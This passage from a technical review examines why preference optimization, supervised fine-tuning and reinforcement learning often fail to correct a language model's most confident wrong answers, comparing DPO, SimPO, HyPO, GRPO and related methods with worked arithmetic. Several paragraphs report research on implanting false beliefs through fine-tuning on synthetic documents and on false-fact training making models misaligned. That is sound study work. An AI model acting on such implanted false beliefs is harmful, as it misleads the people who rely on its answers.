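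Pairs with small gaps were not always easy to correct either. One of the three pairs with gaps below 0.5 ended with a loss of 0.86, so it had also moved the wrong way.

### What a pair's ranking leaves out

The VPN pair also shows why some wrong rankings may not matter. "You're welcome." is a reasonable reply, and it ranks higher largely because it is short. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and a rejected one has 20 tokens averaging −1.5. The preferred response is more likely per token, but the totals are −100 and −30, so $c$ is 70. Nobody needs to correct such a ranking, because doing so would only make one particular long text more likely than one particular short one.

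Averaging per token removes most of this distortion. In the table above, it raises AlpacaFarm accuracy from about 42% to 54%, which is still close to guessing. But a model doesn't sample from per-token averages, so a better score on that measure doesn't necessarily mean better output.

A pair's ranking may also be a poor guide to what the model generates. Suppose a model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.001, the rejected one 0.002 and some third reply 0.90. The model will usually generate the third reply, however training leaves the pair ranked. The rejected reply is the model's strongest error only if no other wrong answer is more likely. That holds for "BMW" on the Volvo question, but often not for off-policy rejected replies.

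In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), who had both worked on the ranking study, prove a formal version of this objection. They require an evaluation to score a response higher when people are more likely to prefer it, and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy doesn't meet the second. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what preference training changes inside a model, and they don't recommend it as a measure of quality either.

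Chen and colleagues also found that a model can learn to rank more pairs correctly while GPT-4 prefers its responses less often. During one pass of DPO on Pythia 2.8B, they generated 500 responses at various checkpoints and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. At first, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model learned in pre-training.

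### Weakening or removing the reference

Since the reference model's mistake is what raises the bar, an obvious remedy is to give it less influence. Chen and colleagues multiply $c$ by a factor $\gamma$:

$$L^{\gamma} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m + \gamma c)\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has $\gamma = 1$, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference. For a gap of 50 and $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weights are as follows.

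| $\gamma$ | Weight at the start | Weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0 (reference-free) | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Without the reference, a wrongly ranked pair always has a weight above one half, but nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together at values of 1.25 and above, where the reference is strong, but diverged for models that had moved far from the reference.

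The best-known reference-free loss is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024. It compares log-probabilities per token and asks the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin $C$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - C\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, compared it with DPO on UltraFeedback. On data like the training set, SimPO raised ranking accuracy from 69.7% to 78.0% for Mistral-7B and from 64.7% to 78.1% for Llama-3-8B, both starting from base models with SFT. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, it scored slightly lower than DPO.

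These comparisons may make SimPO look better than it is. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by whole-response probabilities, but they also treat ranking by a method's own score as equivalent. SimPO's score is per token, so the two rankings can disagree whenever the responses differ in length, as in the example with 100 and 20 tokens.

After training with either DPO or SimPO, the four models still usually wrongly preferred the more polished response on RM-Bench's hard pairs, regardless of how their average accuracy changed. In these pairs, the worse response has the better style. The models ranked only 13% to 19% of them correctly after DPO and 18% to 24% after SimPO. On pairs where style and quality agree, they were correct about 90% of the time after DPO.

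Deng and colleagues propose a loss called AMaPO. It replaces SimPO's fixed margin with one that grows for pairs ranked worse than the current batch's average and is zero for the rest. AMaPO did little better on the hard pairs, scoring 16% to 25%.

### Removing the reference only where it is wrong

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, keep the reference for pairs it ranks correctly and drop it for the others. They call a pair "pessimistic" when the reference favours the rejected response, and "premature satisfaction" the fading of the DPO gradient while such a pair is still in the wrong order. Their loss, HyPO, is

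$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m + \min(c, 0))\big)$$

When $c$ is negative, the loss is ordinary DPO. When $c$ is positive, the loss depends on $m$ alone, as with $\gamma = 0$. In the paper's worked example, $\beta = 1$ and training has narrowed a gap from 3 to 1. DPO's weight has already fallen to 0.119, while HyPO's is 0.731.

A better reference model still leaves many wrong rankings to correct. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested three Llama-3-8B reference models on UltraFeedback, and even the best, which had already been trained with SimPO, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

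Under identical settings, the model trained with DPO ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly and the one trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% correctly, which still leaves about four pairs in ten wrong. The HyPO model's answers also beat the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. The next table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
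|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

SimPO beats DPO in every row, so removing the reference doesn't always lower the win rate, despite the late decline in Pythia. Besides the new loss, the HyPO column includes a reference model already trained with SimPO and an extra margin that every pair must reach. On the Llama models, removing these two additions reduced HyPO's advantage over DPO from 8.9 points to 4.7 on average, so a little over half of the gain came from dropping the reference on pessimistic pairs.

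### Whether the wrong pairs deserve more weight

HyPO assumes the preference labels are correct. If the reference model disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, HyPO pushes the trained model harder towards the mistake than DPO would, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead corrects for possible mislabelling in the pairs that the model contradicts. In simulations with randomly flipped labels, its relative error in estimating the true preferences was 0.381, compared with 0.632 for DPO. Which approach works better presumably depends on how many of the disagreements are labelling errors.

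In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found that giving difficult pairs less weight can help. They multiply the DPO loss by $p^{0.05}$, where $p = \sigma(\beta(m+c))$, so pairs with a low $p$ count for less. This raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from DPO's 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B Instruct, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. When they gave difficult pairs more weight instead, the model did worse than with DPO.

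This is weaker evidence against HyPO than it seems, because the two papers mean different things by a wrong pair. In FocalPO, a pair is wrong when the preferred response has become less likely relative to the rejected one since training began. A pair whose gap has narrowed from 50 to 30 therefore counts as correct and keeps nearly all its weight, whereas HyPO would apply a much stronger correction to it. The comparison within FocalPO is also uneven, because the version that emphasised difficult pairs used an exponent of 1, twenty times as large as the other version's. Since the results are win rates, they don't show how many rankings either version corrected.

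Extra weight on some pairs can even create a wrong ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so raising the best response's probability lowers the middle one's. The data contain 50 comparisons of the middle response with the worst, and five of each of the other two pairs. DPO fits the 50 comparisons by raising the middle response's probability to 0.47, which leaves the worst at 0.32 and the best at 0.21. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best response ranks first at 0.48, but the worst, at 0.31, still ranks above the middle one, at 0.21.

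## Fine-tuning examples a model still gets wrong

DPO can leave a wrong ranking in place because its push on a pair fades before the ranking flips. SFT doesn't have this weakness. In the four-answer example, one SFT step on the correct answer pushed the strongest error down more than any other wrong answer and put the correct answer first. If an error survives SFT on the same prompt where it occurs, its survival must have another explanation.

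High confidence alone is not enough, at least in the softmax arithmetic. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the wrong one leads by a logit gap of $g$. SFT on the right answer narrows the gap at a rate of twice the wrong answer's probability, so the push stays strong until the two are level. For small steps, the training needed to get there (step size times number of steps) is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g + 1 - e^{-g}\right)$$

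| Wrong answer's probability | Logit gap | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.54 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.79 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 5.10 |

An error to which the model assigns 99.99% probability takes only 3.3 times as much training to overtake as one at 90%. But this calculation assumes each example's logits can change independently. In a real network, all the examples share parameters, so training on one can undo progress on another.

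### How 15% of the examples stayed unlearned

*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get their own training examples right after fine-tuning. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned after the training loss had levelled off.

Free-text responses are hard to grade consistently, so Xue and colleagues turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option alongside several plausible wrong ones. For the prompt "Explain what deep learning is", the correct option describes a machine learning method based on neural networks, and one of the wrong options describes a rule-based system. They used this format only for testing and ran SFT on the original text.

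The model answered each question five times, and an example counted as unlearned if the share of correct answers was below 0.2, which means all five were wrong. This can happen without a confident error, since a model guessing at random among four options would get all five wrong on about 24% of questions. However, Xue and colleagues report that the same examples failed across random seeds and sampling runs, which pure guessing would not explain.

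They attribute the failures to five causes and test a remedy for each.

| Cause | Share | Remedy | Accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the necessary knowledge | 18.7% | Continued pre-training | About 8 to 14 |
| The label conflicts with what the base model learned | 13.2% | Continued pre-training | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Similar training examples have contradictory labels | 14.1% | Remove wrong labels and separate the rest | 2.5 to 2.9 |
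| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | 17.4% | Shuffle and repeat examples | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Training ends too early | 14.6% | Train for more epochs | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The shares add up to only 78%, and the gains come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the causes.

Some of these causes don't depend on the model having a strong existing belief. If half the copies of a question have one label and half another, the SFT loss is lowest when each label gets a probability of 0.5. Later training can also restore an old answer without erasing the new one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model invented facts that contradicted its existing knowledge. When later training made the model stop answering with those facts, statements of them kept some of the log-probability they had gained.

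Longer SFT did little to help with missing knowledge. On the medical dataset MedQA, going from two epochs of SFT to ten raised the share of learned examples from 65.3% to 66.8%, while continued pre-training followed by SFT raised it to 82.1%. The extra epochs should make the training responses much more probable, so the small gain suggests that the test partly measures something else, such as whether a model can match learned text to a lettered option.

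### Whether confidence is what protects an error

Xue and colleagues say that high-confidence errors tend to resist correction. To find such errors, they gave the base model the multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They flagged each question the model got wrong with a probability above a threshold, which they describe only as "predefined". They then collected reference material on the flagged questions, mixed it with general text, continued pre-training on the mixture and repeated supervised fine-tuning.

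Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The smallest gain was 1.6 points, for LLaMA2-13B on questions about social situations, and the largest was 2.8 points, for Qwen-7B on science questions. The share of flagged questions fell by between 24% and 29% in relative terms, so most of the confident errors remained despite the remedy. For Qwen-7B on the science questions, the share fell from 12.3% to 8.8%.

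These results don't isolate confidence as the cause, because Xue and colleagues don't report a comparison of confident and unconfident errors on similar questions after identical SFT. Their remedy also supplies missing facts and adds training data, either of which could raise accuracy. Continued pre-training on the same amount of material about other questions would have been a useful control.

Missing knowledge is also hard to tell apart from conflicting knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact can be confidently wrong even if it never learned a competing one. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that as models learn facts about some people, they start to hallucinate about people who weren't in their training data. Fine-tuning on those people then takes many steps to overcome the false predictions.

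The multiple-choice format can inflate confidence too. Suppose that in a free-form answer, a model would give one wrong answer a probability of 0.10, the right answer 0.02 and two other wrong answers 0.005 each. If it had to choose among these four and their relative probabilities stayed the same, the first wrong answer would get 77%. In *The Alignment Paradox*, base models made high-confidence errors on 0.2% to 0.5% of 22,267 factual queries, whereas Xue and colleagues flagged 9% to 15% of their questions. The models, questions and thresholds differ, so format is only one possible reason for the gap.

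The 13.2% share in the table is based on a different criterion from the confidence flag. An unlearned example counts as a conflict if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after SFT, which measures how far they moved, exceeds 0.3. Suppose SFT lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises that of the right one from 0.05 to 0.25. The divergence is only about 0.04, so the example would not count as a conflict even though a confident error survived. The criterion picks out examples where the model's predictions changed a great deal but were still wrong.

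### Evidence that SFT does override confident predictions

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, report nearly the opposite problem. They study "confident conflicts", which are training tokens with a low probability at positions where the model's predictions have low entropy, with nearly all the probability on a few other tokens. Ordinary SFT drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero, so the model did learn the targets it had initially given low probability, but the training also caused forgetting elsewhere.

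Researchers trained three models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 19,000 solutions to maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average maths score of the smallest, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 68.3 to 69.4, but lowered its average on general benchmarks from 81.1 to 76.5. In a pilot, ignoring the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the forgetting.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce. But most of the gradient with respect to the logits comes from the target's low probability, not from the model's certainty. If the target has probability 0.01 and a single wrong token has the rest, the gradient has length 1.40. If 99 wrong tokens share the rest equally, the length is still about 1.0.

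Diao and colleagues multiply each token's SFT loss by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 69.3 on maths and 80.1 on the general benchmarks. But the method weakens the correction of confident errors. In the four-answer example, where the strongest error has probability 0.60, the multiplier is about 0.33. In the more peaked version, where that probability is 0.96, the multiplier is 0.07, which removes most of the correction. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise against using the method to correct outdated facts.

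The paper's evidence on errors is indirect. When the model confidently predicts something other than what a worked solution says, the difference is probably often just wording, as in the paper's example of a label that reads "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". Low loss on the training text also doesn't show that the model answers correctly when someone rephrases the question.

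*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how a model's prior belief affects fine-tuning. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct believe 24 false claims, one at a time, usually by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news events to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The probability the model assigned to the false option before training predicted how well the training worked, accounting for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

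This supports the view that strong beliefs are harder to change, but it doesn't isolate the effect of confidence either. The law of gravity is connected to far more of a model's knowledge than the outcome of one news event is, so a false version of the law contradicts more of what the model has learned. Correcting a real error may be easier, because the right answer usually agrees with the rest of the model's knowledge.

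Slocum and colleagues also found that a model can apply a new belief in one context but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether an error has survived SFT can therefore depend on the prompt.

Overriding what a model knows may cause problems beyond forgetting. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on false facts can make a model misaligned, including when those facts are realistic outcomes of recent events. Correctly updating outdated knowledge may carry a similar risk, since it also contradicts what the model learned before. Xue and colleagues' remedy, continued pre-training, also lowered OLMo2-7B's scores on all six general benchmarks they report, by 1.2% to 8.1%.

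### Training on corrections

The fine-tuning described so far trains a model directly on the content it is meant to learn, whether true or false. In a pilot reported in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) instead trained models to recover after a mistake. They started from on-policy self-distillation, in which a model answers a question and then learns from the next-token predictions of a frozen copy of itself that is given a worked solution.

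Qiu and Agarwal used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and chose maths questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in a wrong attempt and wrote a hint for repairing it. A frozen copy of the model was given the hint and the solution, and continued the attempt from the error. Qiu and Agarwal kept the continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the solution.

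The 4B model had 125 questions, of which 25 were held out for testing, and the 8B model had 102, of which 20 were held out. Each run had 48 updates and was repeated with three random seeds. SFT on the corrections replaced a quarter, half or all of the self-distillation updates. The table leaves out the runs in which SFT replaced a quarter of the updates.

| Measure | Before training | Self-distillation only | Half corrections | All corrections |
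|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B: loss per token on held-out corrections | 0.414 | 0.441 | 0.384 | 0.361 |
| 4B: accuracy continuing from an error | 91.5% | 93.8% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| 4B: accuracy starting from the question | 88.0% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| 8B: loss per token on held-out corrections | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.397 | 0.385 |
| 8B: accuracy continuing from an error | 86.3% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
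| 8B: accuracy starting from the question | 87.5% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 90.6% |

Training made the held-out corrections more likely. For the 4B model trained only on corrections, the typical probability per token rose from 0.66 to 0.70. But recovery from errors didn't reliably improve, and self-distillation alone did better on that measure for both models. Even when Qiu and Agarwal supplied the first 32 tokens of a correction, the same 4B model was right 85.8% of the time, down from 91.0% before training, so the trouble wasn't just in starting one.

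Training only on corrections also lowered the 4B model's average on five competition maths benchmarks from 60.4% to 53.2%. When Qiu and Agarwal instead trained it on its own unaided recoveries from the same errors, matched for length, it averaged 59.5%. The content of the corrections therefore caused most of the drop, rather than SFT on a small dataset.

The pilot provides little evidence about strongest errors. The models already recovered from between 86% and 92% of the held-out mistakes, which left little room for improvement, and each held-out question accounted for 4 or 5 percentage points of the score. The models could also already reach the right answers.

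Correction training worked better where models had rarely corrected themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either a user's message or the model's own answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often corrected the user but rarely itself. Fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces, many of which included corrections, cut this gap by 76%. On altered grade-school maths problems, the fine-tuned model reached the right answer 36% of the time when the error was in its own answer and 56% when it was in a user's message.

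These inserted errors may not be ones the model would make itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have learned the right answers to the rest.

A model can also learn to admit an error without learning to fix it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), supervised fine-tuning raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B retracted from 11% to 79%, on questions similar to the training data. But a retraction doesn't supply the right answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) altered Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations to push it off topic. After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, the model tried to correct itself more often, but each attempt was no more likely than before to improve the answer.

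## Reinforcement learning when the most likely answer is wrong

Unlike SFT on corrections, reinforcement learning learns only from the model's own answers. When a wrong answer dominates, the model mostly produces that answer and may hardly ever produce the right one for training to reward.

### Probability times advantage

Suppose again that each answer is a single token with its own logit, and that answer $a$ earns a reward $r_a$. The average reward is $J = \sum_a p_a r_a$. A small increase in $z_a$ raises $p_a$ at the rate $p_a(1-p_a)$ and lowers every other $p_b$ at the rate $p_a p_b$. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

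$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = p_a r_a - p_a \sum_b p_b r_b = p_a\,(r_a - J)$$

The difference $r_a - J$ is the answer's advantage, so each answer's logit moves by the answer's probability times its advantage. This is the softmax policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's probabilities over its outputs. GRPO estimates this gradient from samples and then rescales it.

Now suppose the strongest error earns half the reward of the correct answer. A coding task might give half marks to a program that passes half the tests. A checker that accepts the wrong answer half the time has the same effect on average. The average reward in this example is 0.46.

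| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest error | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.04 | +0.0360 |
| Correct answer | 0.01 | 1 | +0.54 | +0.0054 |
| The rest | 0.09 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.0414 |

The correct answer has a much larger advantage than the error, but the error's logit grows nearly seven times as fast because the error is 90 times as likely. The error's advantage is positive only because the worthless answers pull the average reward below 0.5.

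If we treat the rest as one answer and repeat the step with a step size of 1, the correct answer's probability falls to about 0.006 by step 90. The error's probability peaks at about 0.985 around step 190, shortly after the correct answer becomes more likely than the rest and the error's advantage turns negative. The correct answer becomes the most likely after about 370 steps. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady progress.

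With strictly right-or-wrong rewards, the error gets zero reward and the average reward is 0.01. The error's logit then falls by 0.009 and the correct answer's rises by 0.0099, but the correct answer still needs about 60 steps to overtake the error.

Reinforcement learning is slow here because, when only one answer earns a reward, $J$ equals that answer's probability $p_c$, so the policy gradient is $p_c$ times the SFT gradient on that answer. For two answers separated by a logit gap $g$, the training needed to make them equally likely is $g + \sinh g$, where $\sinh g = (e^g - e^{-g})/2$. The table compares this with the earlier figures for SFT.

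| Wrong answer's probability | Training needed with SFT | Training needed with the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 1.54 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 2.79 | 54 |
| 99.99% | 5.10 | 5,009 |

Confidence barely protects an error from SFT in this arithmetic, but it protects an error very well from reinforcement learning.

### Long delays near a wrong answer

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) simulates a choice between three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The simulation used exact gradients, so sampling luck played no part. In both runs, the worst answer started with a probability of 0.94. When the best answer started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the model was close to optimal after 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000 steps.

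The second-best answer caused the delay. The initially most likely answer had a reward of only 0.1, which was below average, so its probability fell from the start. The second-best answer had five times the best answer's probability and nearly the same advantage, so its probability grew faster and it came to dominate. By then the best answer was rare and its reward was only 0.1 higher, so this new error was much harder to remove than the original one.

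Mei and colleagues prove that the policy gradient eventually reaches the best answer from any starting point. After $t$ steps, the shortfall in average reward is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best answer has during training. If that probability falls to 0.006, as in the half-marks example, $1/c^2$ is about 28,000, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for a run of ordinary length.

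One remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out. Mei and colleagues prove that training then converges exponentially fast to probabilities proportional to $e^{r_a/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the bonus. The starting probabilities no longer affect the final ranking. With $\tau = 0.2$, the half-marks example would end with the correct answer at 0.92 and the error at 0.08. However, the bonus prevents the error from disappearing completely.

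Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the original goal and change the gradient. They trace the trap to answers that are even worse than the favourite, since these make the favourite look better than average. Their method multiplies each answer's contribution by a gate,

$$w_a = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(r_a - J)\,(-\log p_a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets how sharp the gate is. The gate is close to 1 for a rare answer with a high reward and close to 0 for a rare answer with a low one. In the half-marks example with $\eta = 1$, the error's logit still gains on the correct answer's, but by only 0.0017 per step instead of 0.0306. In the limit of a perfectly sharp gate, which discards every below-average answer, the error's logit falls by 0.0013 and the correct answer's rises by 0.0050.

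Mei and Osband prove an upper bound on the escape time for this sharp limit. They describe it as logarithmic in the ratio of the most likely answer's probability to the best answer's, but the bound is also divided by the total probability of all answers except the most likely one. If the most likely answer has a probability of 99.99%, this division multiplies the bound by 10,000, so a very confident error can still take a long time to remove.

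They also tested the method on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They first trained it for up to 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image, then ran 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The final error rate rose steadily with the length of the bad training under the ordinary policy gradient, but stayed about the same with the gate. Every wrong digit earned zero reward in this test, so the wrong digit the network had learned never had a positive advantage. The improvement therefore can't come from removing the trap the theory describes. It may come from the extra weight the gate gives to rare successes.

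The gate can also do harm when one parameter controls behaviour in several situations. Mei and Osband construct a case in which an action earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in another, and a single parameter sets its probability in both. The ordinary gradient correctly drives that probability to zero. The sharp gate filters out the large loss because that outcome is below average, so the probability settles at 1/11.

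### When every sampled answer is wrong

All of this assumes exact gradients. GRPO updates the model using only the answers it samples, and with right-or-wrong rewards, a group whose answers are all wrong provides no training signal. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that a group of eight contains no correct answer is $0.99^8$, or 92%. Even a group of 64 has none 53% of the time. The more probable "BMW" is as an answer to the Volvo question, the more often all eight answers are "BMW", and GRPO then does not lower its probability because no answer in the group is worse than average.

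Groups with at least one right and one wrong answer do give a signal, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive its exact size. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the update on the prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the right answers more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the corresponding average for the wrong answers. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.33 when one in eight is right, and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong.

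A single success in a group of eight therefore produces two thirds of the largest possible factor, but such successes are rare when the model usually answers wrongly. Averaged over all groups of eight, the factor is about 0.026 for a prompt with a 1% success rate and 0.47 for a prompt with a 50% success rate.

Bay and Yearick use the identity to compare three versions of the algorithm. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the update proportional to the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. With one success in eight, that factor is 0.11, compared with 0.33 for GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples replacements.

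The division greatly reduces the training needed to overtake a confident error. With very large groups, it multiplies the policy gradient by $1/\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$, and the training needed becomes $2\sinh(g/2)$. For an error with 99% probability, this is 9.8, compared with 54 without the division. At 99.99%, it is 100, compared with 5,009. Groups of practical size get only part of this benefit. At a 1% success rate, a group of eight gets about a quarter of the large-group signal.

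Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable success rate. Over 150 steps, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while the version without the division reached 0.88. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Because the simulated prompts shared no parameters, the experiment doesn't show how training on one prompt might help or interfere with another.

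Groups without disagreement are common on real problems. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 maths problems from the Big-Math dataset to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would give no training signal. This figure includes groups in which every answer is right, which need no correction. In 64 attempts at each problem, the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.

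In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) counted only the all-wrong groups. When they trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, more than 35% of prompts produced no correct answer. They also compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong prompts and relative test score. This correlation doesn't show how much harm those prompts do, because a version that learns better for any other reason would also solve more of its training problems.

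Their remedy starts with eight answers per prompt. If all are wrong, the model generates two more at a time until one is correct or the sampling budget runs out. If none is correct, they replace the observed success rate with a cautious estimate, $(c+1)/(n+2)$ for $c$ successes in $n$ attempts. Zero out of eight becomes 0.1, so every wrong answer scores slightly below the estimated average and training lowers its probability.

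The method used about 48% less computation than GRPO for the same total number of sampled answers and scored as well or slightly better. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, however, only the extra attempts can supply a correct answer to reinforce. Penalising failures alone may just make a different wrong answer the most likely one.

### Why on-policy sampling targets the strongest error

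When training does get a signal, sampling from the current model directs most of the correction at the strongest error. In the four-answer example, where the strongest error A has probability 0.60 and the correct answer C has 0.25, a group of eight contains on average 4.8 copies of A, 2 of C, 1 of B and 0.16 of D. GRPO gives every wrong answer in a group the same negative advantage, so A receives the most correction because it appears most often.

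The exact gradient follows the same pattern. A's logit falls by 0.15, B's by 0.03 and D's by 0.005, while C's rises by 0.19. Each change is a quarter of what SFT on C would produce, because C's probability is 0.25. Since A's logit falls the most, A must lose probability. With strictly right-or-wrong rewards and independent logits, the average update therefore always weakens the strongest error, as long as the right answer has some probability.

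Wrong samples aren't even necessary for this. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, train only on the correct answers that a model samples. They prove that the downward push on a wrong answer's logit is

$$p\,\big[1 + \beta(\log p + H)\big]$$

where $p$ is the wrong answer's probability, $H$ is the entropy of the distribution and $\beta$ is the weight of an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the push is exactly proportional to $p$, as in SFT. The bonus adds to it for the most likely errors.

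Their loss also gives the correct samples a total weight of 1, however few they are, so one success in a group produces a full SFT-sized update. Prompts with no correct sample still contribute nothing. On the AIME 2025 competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model trained this way scored 36.67%, compared with 30.00% after GRPO. That is 11 problems out of 30 rather than 9, if each figure comes from a single attempt.

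### Evidence for concentration

Several papers from 2026 nevertheless argue that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever was already likely. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same policy gradient and write it for a pair of outcomes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.60. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but their logits rise by 0.18 and 0.06, so the more likely one pulls further ahead even though they are equally good.

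The same equation predicts the opposite for wrong answers that earn no reward. Their advantages are negative, so the more likely of two errors loses probability faster and the gap between them narrows. Outcome collapse, Sinha and colleagues' term for a loss of variety among well-rewarded answers, protects the strongest error only if that error also earns a high reward.

In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region. Sinha and colleagues fix this by dividing each reward by the share of the group that produced the same outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. In the half-marks example, the correct answer would end at two thirds and the error at one third, whatever their starting probabilities, but the method can't reinforce a correct answer that never appears in a group.

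Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that the squeezing effect also operates in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 maths problems and found that its success rate did not improve on some test problems. On AIME 2025, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily with more training.

Squeezing would produce both results, but neither includes a measurement of the probability of any wrong answer. A model that had stopped exploring for some other reason could give the same results. As a remedy, Huo and colleagues alternate GRPO with training the model to imitate some of its own less likely responses. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of BRUMO competition problems solved within 128 attempts from 53.33% to 63.33%, or from 16 problems to 19. The gain shows that spreading probability out can help, but it doesn't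 show what had concentrated it.

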